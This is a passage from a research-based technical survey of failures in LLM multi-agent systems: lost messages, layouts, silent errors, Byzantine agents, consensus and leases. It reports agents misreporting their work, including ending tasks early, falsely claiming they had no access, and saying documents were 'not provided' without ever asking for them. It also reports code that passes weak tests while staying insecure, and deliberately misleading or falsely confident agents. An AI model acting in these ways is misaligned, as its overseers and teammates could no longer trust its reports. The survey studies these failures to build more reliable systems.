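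In the main tests, the drones completed about 99% of missions, whether drones failed often, rarely or never. Training with failures did not consistently help. Varying the starting team size from one to eight drones during training was enough. When one of five drones fails, the other four are in a situation already covered by training with teams of four. Drones trained only in teams of five did much worse as the failure rate rose.

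Part of this success comes from how the simulation handles a failure. Each drone receives a list of its active teammates' positions and the sensors still to visit, and a failed drone disappears from the list immediately. The survivors therefore face only fail-stop faults, and never have to work out whether a silent teammate has failed. A failed drone also cannot hold the others in place, the way robots with broken motors did in Bjerknes and Winfield's swarm. The drones are interchangeable too, since any of them can visit any sensor. Lamenza and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences between versions could be due to chance.

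*Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents to cope with disrupted cooperation in simulated battles, then disabled one unit so that it stood still but stayed in view. In one recorded battle, weaker units fell back while a healthier one held the front, and the survivors then concentrated their fire and won. In another, the group reorganized and succeeded even though the disabled unit was its only source of healing. These are two individual examples, and they do not show how often trained agents recover this way.

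Losing team members can make learning harder. *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems* (2025) found that average reward fell significantly when team membership could change. If the reward suddenly drops, the learning algorithm cannot easily distinguish a bad choice by the agent from a weakened team.

*Turnover-Orthogonal Credit Assignment for Open-Team Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes estimating the unavoidable loss from replacing a teammate separately from the value of the remaining agent's response. Suppose two agents each have to cover one landmark, and a slow agent replaces the fast one. The team's reward drops even if the remaining agent does exactly what it did before, so that agent should not get the blame. If it moves to cover the landmark the fast agent left, it should get credit, although the same move would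 have been pointless if no agent had been replaced.

The same approach could help train language-model agents. When C disappears, the coordinator would get credit for finding another source of prices and no penalty for a late report. However, the method assumes that, given what has happened so far, the survivors' current actions and changes in membership are independent. That assumption would be wrong if A silenced C by using up the team's shared rate limit.

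## How the layout of the system decides the damage

Even an agent that reacts sensibly to silence cannot use information that has no way to reach it. Zhou and colleagues measured how much this matters by running the same tasks with the same faults in three layouts. Their study covers more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks, including using simulated websites, fixing software and doing office work. They used three model configurations, built on DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B.

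### Following one missing message through three layouts

The layouts differ in how evidence gets from the worker that collects it to the agent that decides:

- **Chain.** A planner instructs a worker, the worker passes its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to a decision-maker.
- **Supervisor with one worker.** The supervisor assigns the task, receives the evidence, checks it and decides.
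- **Second path.** This is the chain with one extra link, which carries a copy of the worker's evidence straight to the decision-maker.

Zhou and colleagues call these layouts sequential, hierarchical and flat. They label four points where a message can go wrong, I1 to I4. I1 is the message that starts the task, which they left alone because losing it can keep the run from starting. I2 is a request to act, such as the planner's instruction to the worker. I3 is an observation, meaning a result returned by a website or tool. I4 is the handoff of finished evidence to the agent that checks it or makes the decision.

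If the request at I2 is lost, the worker has nothing to do and no layout has any evidence to pass on. If an observation is lost at I3, the worker lacks a piece of the evidence unless it looks again. If the handoff is lost at I4, the evidence exists, but the verifier in the chain and the supervisor in the second layout never receive it. Only the layout with a second path still delivers it.

### What the second path saved

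Across all runs with faults, the layout with a second path completed 53.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% for the chain and 3.2% for the supervisor with one worker. These averages depend heavily on which faults the researchers chose. In the main set of runs, five of the six fault types occurred at I4, the point the extra link bypasses.

In matched runs where the evidence handoff went missing, switching from the chain to the second path turned 584 failures into successes and caused no new failures, a gain of 66.5 percentage points. When the handoff arrived corrupted, the gain was 42.3 points. For faults at I2 and I3, the layouts differed by less than one point because both paths depended on the same missing information.

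The extra link was also designed to copy the evidence before the fault could affect it, but in a real system, one network problem might disrupt both paths.

The administration tasks, in which agents look things up in a website's management pages, show how much the timing of a loss matters. The table gives the percentage of successful runs with DeepSeek V4 Flash.

| Layout | Lost request (I2) | Lost observation (I3) | Lost evidence handoff (I4) |
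|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 90.7 | 72.2 | 0.0 |
| Supervisor with one worker | 94.6 | 62.5 | 0.0 |
| Second path | 87.0 | 75.9 | 94.4 |

With the other two models, the chain and the supervisor also fell to zero at I4, while the second path kept 96.4% and 100%.

The chain and the supervisor often recovered from a lost observation because the worker was still browsing and could load the page again. In 82 of 110 such runs, a later message contained a new copy of the table the worker needed, and 74 of those runs succeeded. All 28 runs without a later copy failed. Browsing had ended by the time of the evidence handoff, and none of the workflows resumed it.

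The forum, software and office tasks had no such loop, so no matched run recovered from a lost request or observation in any layout. The second path still recovered most lost handoffs in the forum and software tasks, but its success rate in the shopping tasks ranged from 0% to 53.3%, depending on the model.

Changing the layout helped far more than changing the model. In 1,408 matched cases, switching to the second path recovered between 19.3% and 27.0% of failures, while switching models recovered between 0.2% and 4.5%. The two changes recovered almost entirely different cases. A better model can make better use of the information it receives, but these workflows gave it no way to fetch missing information. In UnCoBench, by contrast, Huang, Zhang and colleagues let the main agent ask again, and most models did.

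### Noticing a fault is not the same as recovering

Of the 8,335 failures with complete detection records, 1,722 (20.7%) were silent, meaning that work continued past the fault. None of the silent failures came from a lost evidence handoff, the fault that cut the chain and supervisor layouts to zero in the administration tasks. When a handoff was lost, the system detected that something was missing but had no way to get it.

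Partial messages, by contrast, caused 69.6% of the silent failures. In one run, the worker's evidence lacked three required fields, but the verifier accepted it. The final answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure because the evidence did not support it. This scoring is stricter than checking only the answer, so it may overstate how much faulty evidence harms a user who only wants the answer.

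The second path mostly removed failures that were already visible. The following percentages come from matched runs with complete detection records.

| Layout | All failures | Visible failures | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 94.6 | 77.0 | 17.6 |
| Second path | 32.1 | 15.5 | 16.6 |

With the second path in place, about half of the remaining failures were silent. An intact copy of the evidence doesn't help much if the system accepts the damaged one. In the software tasks, partial messages caused every run to fail despite the second path, while corrupted content caused 3.1% to fail. But in the shopping tasks, corrupted content caused 99.6% of runs to fail and partial messages caused 53.0%.

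*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents reacted to each fault, how often the reaction fixed the immediate problem, and how often the task then succeeded. One of the systems tested was Camel, in which two agents pass messages back and forth. When the researchers removed essential information from a message, Camel's agents, running on GPT-5, reacted and repaired the gap every time, but only 67% of the tasks succeeded. A local repair can come too late or leave other damage behind.

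### Resending messages and checking evidence

Zhou and colleagues tested two ways to protect a workflow. *Execution-side protection* resends undelivered messages and discards duplicates so that the worker does not repeat an action. *Evidence protection* checks whether a message contains what the task requires and, if it doesn't, fetches the information again from the source.

Execution-side protection and evidence protection could not replace each other. Of the 106 failures that occurred without protection, execution-side protection alone recovered 67.9% and evidence protection alone recovered the other 32.1%. Execution-side protection raised success from 0% to 100% when messages went missing or arrived twice, but it had little effect on faulty evidence, because a second copy of an incomplete message is also incomplete. Evidence protection raised success from 55.6% to 100% for partial messages,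 and from 50.0% to 100% for evidence with the wrong identity attached.

Fetching the information again also fails if the replacement has the same fault. The researchers tested this by corrupting more and more of the deliveries. Each cell in the table shows how many of 18 runs succeeded without protection and with both mechanisms combined.

| What the fault reached | Chain | Second path |
|---|---|---|
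| The first evidence handoff | 0 → 18 | 18 → 18 |
| The handoff and later attempts to recover | 0 → 0 | 18 → 18 |
| Every path for the evidence | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

In another test with the second path, every run without protection succeeded, even though an agent accepted incorrect evidence at some step in 97.2% of them. This fault was not visible in the final success rate, but it would have mattered as soon as the other path failed. Evidence protection removed these mistakes.

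Fetching the information again only when a check failed, instead of every time, saved two web requests per fault-free run, or about 15% of the chain's total.

These experiments disrupted messages while the agents kept working. Resending works because the sender still has the message. If a worker crashes before finishing, there is no result to resend, and a second link from that worker would carry nothing either.

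### Why an earlier study found hierarchy the safest

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. In their tests, a faulty agent lowered performance by 5.5% in hierarchical systems, 10.5% in flat ones and 23.7% in linear ones. The order was the same with both models they used, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

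The faults in the study were errors in content. One method rewrote an agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes, and the other inserted mistakes directly into its messages, by default in 20% of the lines or sentences. Every message still arrived, so the study measured how well each system copes with undetected wrong output. It did not test what happens when an agent stops answering.

The two studies also use the same names for different layouts. In one of the hierarchical systems that Huang, Zhou and colleagues tested in 2025, two agents debate an answer and a judge decides. The researchers attribute the resilience of such systems to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of the answer to the same subtask. The supervisor in the later study by Zhou and colleagues has only one worker, so it sees only one version. The 2025 study uses "flat" for agents that talk to each other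 in both directions, while the later study uses it for a chain with a bypass.

The studies use different names for their layouts, but the most resilient layout in each gives the deciding agent more than one source. These sources protect against different things, because the bypass delivers a second copy of one worker's result, while the judge receives results from two agents.

To estimate how much the layout affects silent failure, suppose a worker fails to produce its evidence 5% of the time, each path loses that evidence 5% of the time, and all failures are independent.

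| Arrangement | Chance that no evidence arrives |
|---|---|
| One worker, one path | 9.8% |
| One worker, two paths | 5.2% |
| One worker, three paths | 5.0% |
| Two workers, each with its own path | 1.0% |

Because the worker itself has a 5% chance of failing, adding more paths from it cannot reduce the risk below 5%. A second worker with access to the same information can reduce the risk further, as long as no single cause stops both workers.

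Zhou and colleagues isolated the effect of layout better than Huang, Zhou and colleagues did, because they matched runs by task, model and fault. Huang, Zhou and colleagues compared six existing systems that also had different roles, instructions and numbers of agents, so some of the differences between their groups may have other causes. They also report larger losses for the hierarchical systems in their conclusion (12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods) than in their main results (5.5%).

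One of their remedies let agents challenge each other's work and added an inspector that corrects messages. This combination, C+I, recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance, but its success rate dropped to 4.5% when Lee, Kim and Woo stopped agents completely.

### More evidence that chains are fragile

The communication faults in *MAS-FIRE* are duplicated, looping and misdirected messages, so it doesn't include plain message loss either. Its nearest equivalents to silence are missing information and lost memory. When essential information was missing, Camel still solved about 67% of the tasks it could otherwise solve. MetaGPT, a team of software-writing agents, still solved more than 90%, because its agents share a pool of messages where a later agent can look up what an earlier handoff left out.

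The shared pool did not protect MetaGPT from unworkable plans, because each stage builds on the one before. When Jia and colleagues inserted such plans, MetaGPT kept as little as 43.8% of its tasks. Table-Critic, which answers questions about tables and sends doubtful answers back for revision, kept more than 89%. But this kind of loop helps only if the checking agent looks for errors. When the researchers told the checker to trust everything it received and then inserted errors, Table-Critic kept 70.6% of its tasks with DeepSeek-V3 and only 6.3% with GPT-5, which followed the instruction more closely.

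AgentChaos, a testing tool, creates failures closer to non-response. It interferes with the replies agents receive from their language models, for example by replacing them with timeouts, server errors or empty text. On programming problems, the score of a pipeline called MapCoder fell by an average of 46 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. The scores of three systems built around debate, conversation or repeated improvement fell by 15 to 25 points.

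In the figures on the project's web page, the pipeline came last with all four models tested, but the order of the other three systems varied. The page nevertheless reports an identical ranking for every model. Of those three systems, the debating system lost the most with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the least with GPT-5.2. The figures support avoiding pipelines more than they support any particular alternative.

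Agents generally noticed timeouts and server errors and retried. Empty and shortened replies caused more harm because they looked like valid output. When every call to the model failed, as would happen with an expired access key, the differences between layouts disappeared because all the agents depended on the same service.

A late message can also slow a system by much more than the delay itself. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) delayed one handoff by one second in ChatDev, a system whose agents design, write and test software. Runs took 59.2 seconds longer on average, but the median increase was only 6.6 seconds. A few very slow runs must account for most of the average increase, and because run times vary even without a delay, the delay may not have caused all of it. In a simple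 workflow with two agents, the same delay added 1.3 seconds.

### When more paths make things worse

Extra paths must meet at some agent, and that agent can lose information. In an example from *AgentCollabBench* (Mazumder, Dipta and colleagues, 2026), one agent specifies a verified software package and another specifies a different one. Every agent responds and every message arrives, but a third agent combines the two inputs into a complete, valid configuration file that omits the verified package.

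The researchers measured such losses by planting unique strings in messages and recording how far they traveled. The layout explained between 7% and 40% of the variation in how well the strings survived, about as much as the choice of model. Layouts where several branches met lost substantially more requirements than simple chains, because the agent where the branches met tended to drop requirements that only one branch had mentioned. All four models tested were small.

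This ranking reverses the one in the other studies, but the faults again differ. Zhou and colleagues added a second path that carries the same evidence, so when one copy goes missing, the decision-maker has nothing to reconcile. Mazumder and colleagues studied branches that carry different information. A piece of information is less likely to be lost when it has a second path, but extra branches with unrelated or conflicting content give the receiving agent more to overlook.

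### Finding single points of failure in the market report

These results suggest a check that a designer can do before anything fails. The designer lists every piece of information the final decision needs and where it comes from, then crosses out each agent, message and shared service in turn. Each time, the designer checks whether all the information can still reach the decision-maker before the deadline, either by another path or through a new request to a source that still works. If a piece can't, the crossed-out item is a single point of failure for that piece.

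For the prices in the market report, the check gives the following results.

| Crossed out | Can the prices still arrive? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The coordinator's request to C | Only if the coordinator asks again in time | Having C confirm that it has the task |
| C's reply | Only if C sends it again in time | Having C also save its section in a shared folder |
| C, before it has finished | No | Giving D access to the price data |
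| The price database | No | A second source of prices |
| The provider account that all the agents share | No | Separate accounts, with different providers if possible |
| The coordinator | Perhaps, but nobody can publish them | A substitute that can read the finished sections |
| A | Yes | Nothing for the prices, but A's own section on demand needs the same check |

The shared folder corresponds to the second path. It would have saved the report if C had finished at 9:15 and its reply had gone missing, but not if C had crashed at 9:04. Giving D access covers the crash, but it adds a risk of duplicate work if D gets the task while C may still be running. If C and D deliver different prices, the coordinator needs a way to choose between them.

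For each "no" or "only if" in the table, the designer needs to decide what the coordinator should do when the prices don't come. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists a system's response to an unresponsive agent among the things designers should specify, and notes that in practice this response is usually implicit and improvised. For the market report, the designer could decide in advance that the coordinator will ask C once more at 9:20, turn to D at 9:30, and publish with a visible gap at 9:50.

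## When the failed agent keeps sending normal-looking messages

The coordinator starts the fallback plan for the market report only if the prices don't arrive. If C sends a neat table at 9:18 but half the prices are a year old, the coordinator has no reason to start the plan.

The usual failure detectors would count C as healthy, because the table arrives on time and the heartbeats continue. To find the fault, the coordinator needs to compare the prices with something else, such as a second source. The error can also spread, since B may use the wrong prices to compare manufacturers and the summary may then rely on B's comparison. A missing section would leave only one gap, and it would be visible.

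### Agents notice error messages more often than wrong values

C may have received the old prices from a faulty tool. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested how often language-model agents notice such faults. Six models worked through 24 multi-step tasks in simulated environments, including a file system, a trading interface and a travel booking service. A fifth of the 1,920 trials ran without a fault, and Kraishan planned one tool fault for each of the others. Some of these faults produced an explicit error because the tool timed out, had disappeared or no longer accepted one of its parameters. In the rest, the call succeeded but returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number that was off by 20% to 60% or a list that lacked an item.

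In 226 trials the planned fault never occurred, mostly because the agent didn't call the affected tool. For the other trials, the table shows how often agents treated the result as a problem.

| What the tool returned | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| An explicit error | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| A normal result, with no fault | 26.8% |

The kind of explicit error made almost no difference, with rates between 91.2% and 91.6%. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error channel and pay less attention to the content. An agent can recognize an error message without knowing much about the task, but it has to compare a fuel level with the size of the tank to notice that the level is impossible.

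The 26.8% in the last row limits how much a teammate can learn from an agent's complaints. If 5% of tool results are wrong, then by Bayes' rule a result that the agent complains about is wrong only about 10% of the time. If the agent doesn't complain, the chance that the result is wrong falls from 5% to about 3%. So "C raised no concerns about the prices" is weak evidence that the prices are right.

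Kraishan's measure of recovery covers only what the agent changed in the environment, and by that measure wrong values seemed to do little damage. After a wrong value, 60.4% of runs left the environment in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model, while two fault-free runs matched each other 63.3% of the time. If an agent reads a wrong number and repeats it in a report, the environment stays the same, so the measure misses the error. In a team, the next agent works from that report.

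Kraishan told two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check after every tool call whether the result was what they expected, but this did not help. They noticed 60.6% of wrong values without the instruction and 59.6% with it. A short warning did improve detection in an earlier study, but its models were asked to judge a single output, while Kraishan's had to notice the problem during a longer task. Models that reason at length before answering noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts, although they changed their next action more often.

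The experiment tested single agents. The models (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek R1 and V3, and Qwen3) are older, so the rates may not hold for current models. Newer models still vary, with a large gap between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on misaligned evidence in UnCoBench. A language model judged from each agent's text whether the agent had noticed the fault, so an agent that noticed the fault but didn't mention it was counted as having missed it.

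### How one agent's error becomes another's input

The false "Hugging Face platform crisis" in Wu's personal-assistant system passed through several components before it reached the user:

1. A nightly job collected material from about 290 notes. A malformed character in one scraped text cut short a request to a language model.
2. The software that forwards requests to the model rejected the incomplete request and returned an error.
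3. A logging function wrote the error to the output stream that the next step read as data, so error messages filled the cache where extracts from the notes should have been.
4. A second model call, with instructions to find themes across the notes, turned the error messages into the analysis that the user received.

The failure was visible at step 2 but silent from step 3 onward, because nothing marked the text as an error anymore. The most important of Wu's several repairs added a single operator that sent log messages to a separate stream. In another incident, the system saved an automatic alert in the user's chat history as if it were an ordinary message. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied with invented instructions for changing the computer's security settings.

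A person caught about 70% of the silent failures by noticing something odd in the output. The system's 4,286 automated tests and 827 other checks kept passing during most of the incidents. Wu reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that the checks in place beforehand would not have fully prevented any of them. Checks added afterward at least partly prevented 13 from recurring.

These shares describe one system over eight weeks. Its two operators, Wu and an AI assistant, classified the incidents without independent reviewers. Wu warns that the 70% may reflect an unusually attentive user, and the study can't include undiscovered failures.

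Unlike the second model in Wu's system, the receivers in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had evidence of their own, such as text passages or a description of a database. Each receiver answered the same questions with and without a message from another agent. In 2,667 cases, the receiver answered correctly without the message. With the message, it answered 297 of these (11.1%) incorrectly, and the rate reached 32% for one combination of model and task. Gong and colleagues examined 82 of these reversals and found that the receiver had copied the other agent's wrong answer in 77.

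Three simple remedies made little difference to how often receivers adopted the error: labeling the message "unverified tool output", instructing receivers to prioritize their own evidence, and having them answer the question themselves before seeing the message. Better senders made fewer mistakes, but receivers still copied some of those.

Discarding all messages would also do harm, because removing a correct message lowered accuracy by 20.7 to 25.4 points. Gong and colleagues estimate that a filter for suspicious messages improves accuracy only if more than about 66% of its removals are right for database queries, and 94% for one set of multi-step questions. Telling the receiver exactly where the error was worked better than a general warning, but this requires finding the error first.

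Current models can accept other agents' claims just as readily. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 2,500 runs with models including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. Each agent worked for a different person or organization and had its own private files. The paper found no case of an agent going back to a source unprompted to check another agent's factual claim. It concludes that such a group is only as reliable as its least reliable member, unless the protocol includes a check.

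One agent in the study could reach the web through its command line but reported that it had no access, because its browser tool was switched off. When other agents accepted such false reports, the whole group could stop trying. Noticing a contradiction did not always prevent failure. A shopping agent saw that a merchant's promise to restock in 18 days conflicted with a warehouse list showing units available, yet it abandoned the purchase. Shekkizhar and colleagues relied partly on automatic labeling and make claims about which failures occur, not how common each one is.

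An error can occur well before anyone sees its effects. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded steps between the origin of an error and its first symptom.

The system gave a wrong output in 72 of these runs and no answer in only 23. In 90% of the failed runs with Magentic-One, one of the systems studied, there was evidence against the error, but no agent used it.

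### Stopping too early and checking too little

A worker can also report that a task is complete when it isn't. Cemri, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025) include this in MAST, a classification of 14 ways in which teams of language-model agents fail. They applied it to 1,642 recorded runs from seven systems. Three of the 14 concern the end of a task:

| Failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Ending the task too early | 6.2% |
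| Missing or incomplete verification | 8.2% |
| Incorrect verification | 9.1% |

Together they make up almost a quarter of the failures. Many of the teams had an agent to verify the result, but its checks were often superficial. One verifier accepted a chess program because the code compiled, without testing whether it followed the rules of chess. When the researchers added a check against the task's overall goal to one system, its success rate rose by 15.6 points. Most of the runs used models from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. A language model assigned the labels, which agreed substantially but not perfectly with those of human experts.

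Newer models still end tasks too early. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that lead agents routinely submitted a final result before the agents they had contacted replied, and did so more often in larger teams. Some lead agents also wrote that documents were "not provided" when they had never asked the agent that held them. To a reader, such a report looks the same as one from an agent that asked and got no answer.

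Passing a test can also hide a failure. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, examined 1,030 runs in which agents wrote or repaired security-sensitive code. They confirmed 170 cases where the code passed the available tests but was insecure. In one, the agent had to stop outsiders from inserting commands into a program. It added a length check and renamed some variables but left the dangerous call in place, and the code passed because the tests used only harmless inputs. Agents acting as reviewers did not stop the confirmed failures. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so a reviewer may have tended to miss the same problems as the agent that wrote the code.

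*The Hallucination Snowball*, a 2026 study of agents working in a chain, found that false claims survived 58.4% of the time with a single check at the end and 16.2% of the time with a check at every handoff. For the market report, this favors checking C's prices before B uses them. The check also needs information that C's message doesn't contain, such as the date of each price in the original database.

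### Groups that have to agree

A Byzantine agent may also send plausible messages designed to mislead. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether groups of language models can reach agreement despite such agents. Each honest agent started with a random number between 0 and 50. In every round, each agent proposed a number, gave a reason and voted on whether to stop. A run succeeded if the group stopped within 50 rounds and all honest agents held the same number, which at least one of them had started with. No agent had a reason to prefer one number over another.

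Even with no faulty member, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Success fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 75.4% of runs without a warning about malicious agents, but in only 59.1% when the instructions mentioned that some might be present, although none were.

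Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four faulty agents to eight honest ones. The groups rarely settled on an invalid result, so safety stayed mostly intact. The faulty agents mainly damaged liveness, since most failures were stalemates in which time ran out before the group stopped.

This is partly because the group stopped only if at least two-thirds of all agents, including the faulty ones, voted to stop. If the faulty agents never vote to stop, all the votes needed must come from honest agents. The last column below assumes that the honest agents already hold the same number and that each independently votes to stop with 90% probability.

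| Faulty agents | All agents | Votes needed | Honest agents who can hold out | Chance of stopping in a given round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 96% |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 81% |
| 3 | 11 | 8 | 0 | 43% |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 0 | 43% |

With three or four faulty agents, all eight honest agents must vote to stop in the same round, so a single hesitant one can block the decision. A crashed agent would have the same effect as a faulty one that withholds its vote. This voting requirement can't explain every stalemate, because a group with a 43% chance of stopping each round would almost certainly stop within 50 rounds once its honest members agreed and kept voting this way. The honest agents must often have failed to agree or to recognize that they had agreed.

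The faulty agents in this experiment were also weaker than those the theory allows, because they had to send the same message to everyone and could not suppress other agents' messages. The experiment covered only one strategy for them, and both models were small, so the success rates are weak evidence of how current frontier models would perform.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, show that the way agents process each other's proposals can matter more than the number of faulty agents. They ran a similar game with 15 honest agents based on Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model. Classically, a suitable algorithm can tolerate *f* faulty agents if there are at least 3*f* + 1 agents in total, so 15 honest agents could tolerate up to seven faulty ones. With six, the language models did not agree in any of the 30 runs of one test.

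The researchers then added a filter. If there may be *f* faulty agents, the software removes the *f* highest and *f* lowest proposals before an honest agent sees them. Agreement rose to about 100%. In a set of ten runs with no faulty agents, the filter also raised agreement from 60% to 100%, probably because it left the agents a narrower range of numbers to choose from.

### Why some groups seem to beat the classical threshold

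The filter kept working even when the number of faulty agents exceeded the threshold. Anand and Pappas explain that the threshold concerns the worst possible adversary. Their faulty agents pushed toward extreme values, which the filter removes. An adversary that proposed numbers within the honest agents' range might get past it.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that groups of seven language-model agents often gave the right answer with six faulty members, although the classical threshold allows only two. In groups where every agent could talk to every other, the collective answer was right for 90% of the math questions.

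But the "Byzantine" agents in this test were mostly a weaker model, GPT-3.5-turbo, alongside a stronger one, GPT-4o-mini. Before any discussion, 62.9% of the seven agents' answers were correct. Even if the strong agent was always right, the six weak ones must have been right about 57% of the time. They made mistakes but did not work against the group. Each task also had only ten questions, which the researchers chose because strong and weak models performed differently on them.

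Zheng and colleagues also built a method that gives more weight to confident agents. In one version, a small classifier estimates confidence from the model's internal activity. When only one of seven agents started with the right answer, all seven ended with it in fully connected groups. This works if confidence is a reliable sign of correctness and faulty agents can't fake confidence.

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of seven agents in which one always reported 100% confidence. In fully connected groups answering commonsense questions, the share of correct answers fell from 69.0% to 14.3%. In the paper's own method, each agent scores the answers it receives and ignores what the senders report about themselves. With this method, accuracy was 69.5%, even though three of the seven agents counted as faulty, one of them hostile and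 two weak.

This method depends on questions with a correct answer that an agent can at least partly check. If every honest agent can work out that 17 times 23 is 391, they all reach the same answer without exchanging messages, however many liars there are. If only one can work it out but the rest can follow the calculation, one honest message may be enough. The classical theorem covers a harder situation, in which honest agents may start with different preferences and must settle on one using only each other's messages. In the game that Berdoz and colleagues used, no calculation shows that 23 is a better choice than 31.

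The theorem also concerns a stricter standard than a high average score. It gives the conditions under which an algorithm can guarantee that all honest agents reach the same decision, whatever the faulty ones do. A group that answers nine out of ten questions correctly against weak or predictable opponents doesn't have that guarantee, so its success does not contradict the theorem. The failures inside the threshold don't contradict it either, because the theorem establishes that a suitable algorithm exists, not that agents given a prompt will follow one.

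Many systems described as Byzantine-tolerant have a different goal from classical consensus. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) points out that work on combining agents' answers normally assumes a trusted coordinator or well-behaved participants. Jo and Park's design in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) has no leader but needs an honest majority among the agents that score the answers.

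*Certifiable Semantic Agreement* notes that classical protocols also require exact matches. Two honest language models may word the same answer differently, so agents that vote on whole paragraphs could appear to disagree when they don't. In the market report, workers could avoid this by voting on separate fields such as model, price and date. They could settle a dispute over any of these by checking the database, so one worker with the right record could correct several that are wrong. No record can settle whether to publish today or wait for better data, so the number of faulty voters still matters for that decision.

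## Taking over the work of an agent that may still be running

When C's prices don't arrive, the coordinator can give the task to D. This works well if C has crashed, but C may still be running. Suppose C's job includes buying a $5,000 data license, and C is stuck on a slow payment page when the coordinator reassigns the task at 9:30. D buys the license at 9:35, and C's payment goes through a minute later, so the team has paid twice. If both agents then save their prices to the same file, the second save erases the first agent's work.

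### When to take over

The coordinator has to weigh two possible mistakes. It should take over when

P(crashed) × cost of further delay > P(only slow) × cost of duplicated action.

Taking over a worker's task has a lower expected loss than waiting once the probability that the worker has crashed exceeds *R*/(*R* + *W*), where *W* is the loss from waiting longer for a crashed worker and *R* is the loss from repeating a slow worker's actions.

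Suppose waiting another ten minutes for a crashed worker costs $20, and a second price search costs $2 in model calls. The table applies the rule to the search and the license, again assuming that 2% of workers crash and the others answer in five minutes on average.

| | Searching for prices | Buying the license |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of duplication | $2 | $5,000 |
| Crash probability needed | 9% | 99.6% |
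| Silence needed, exponential answer times | 8 minutes | 47 minutes |
| Silence needed, heavy-tailed answer times | 6 minutes | About 9 hours |

The coordinator can reassign the search soon after C takes longer than average. How long it should wait before reassigning the license task depends almost entirely on how often healthy workers are extremely slow, which the coordinator is unlikely to know.

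The rule also assumes that a worker did nothing before it crashed. But C may have paid at 9:03 and crashed at 9:04 without reporting the payment. If 10% of crashed workers had already paid, a takeover would waste at least $500 on average, even if the coordinator were certain that C had crashed. Paying again to avoid a $20 delay would then not be justified, however long C had been silent. The coordinator has to find out whether the payment happened, or make a second attempt harmless.

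In *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems*, Burrows (2006) recalls that before Google had Chubby, most of its distributed systems chose a new leader by improvised methods if duplicated work did no harm, and relied on a human operator if correctness was essential. Chubby, a service that lets programs claim exclusive roles and tasks, removed the need for an operator in many of the systems that had relied on one. Chubby and similar tools reduce the harm done by wrongly suspecting that C is dead, so the coordinator doesn't have to be as sure.

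### Leases

Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, define a lease as a contract that gives its holder specified rights over property for a limited time. They designed leases for computers that keep copies of files from a central server. Before the server changes a file, every computer with a lease on that file must agree. If one is unreachable, the server waits only until that computer's lease expires.

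The coordinator could lease the price task to C for two minutes at a time, and C's host program could renew the lease while C works. If C's host died at 9:04, the task would be free again by 9:06. Shorter leases free a task sooner but need more renewals. In Gray and Cheriton's measurements, a ten-second lease removed 90% of the traffic needed to keep unshared files consistent, and longer leases removed little more.

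If an agent's claim on a task has no time limit, the claim can remain after the agent has stopped running. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that claimed tasks by writing text files to a shared folder and deleted each file when the task was done. It mentions no time limit on these claims. One agent accidentally killed the loop that kept it running. Without a time limit, if an agent stops this way while it holds a claim, the others will keep avoiding its task.

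Leases depend on clocks. If C's clock runs slow or the coordinator's runs fast, the coordinator may free the task while C still considers the task its own. Gray and Cheriton note that the opposite errors cause no harm beyond extra traffic.

Even perfect clocks don't solve the problem, because C can stall at any moment. Kleppmann (2016) points out that a program may check its lease, pause for several minutes, and then write to a file without knowing that the lease has expired. Checking again just before the write doesn't help, because the pause can come between the check and the write. The network can also delay a request after C has sent it. In one incident at GitHub, such delays lasted about 90 seconds.

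Chubby reduces this risk by warning a program when it has lost contact with the lock service. The program can then suspend its work for a grace period, 45 seconds by default, while it waits to learn whether its claim is still valid. With a language-model agent, the host program should suspend the work by blocking the agent's tool calls. The model may not notice that its time has run out, since Carlini found that his agents couldn't tell time and would spend hours running tests.

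### Numbered tokens

An expired lease allows D to start but doesn't stop C. To stop C, the file server or other resource has to refuse its requests. Kleppmann describes how a *fencing token*, a number that increases with every new claim, makes this possible:

1. C claims the task and receives the number 33.
2. C stalls, and its lease expires.
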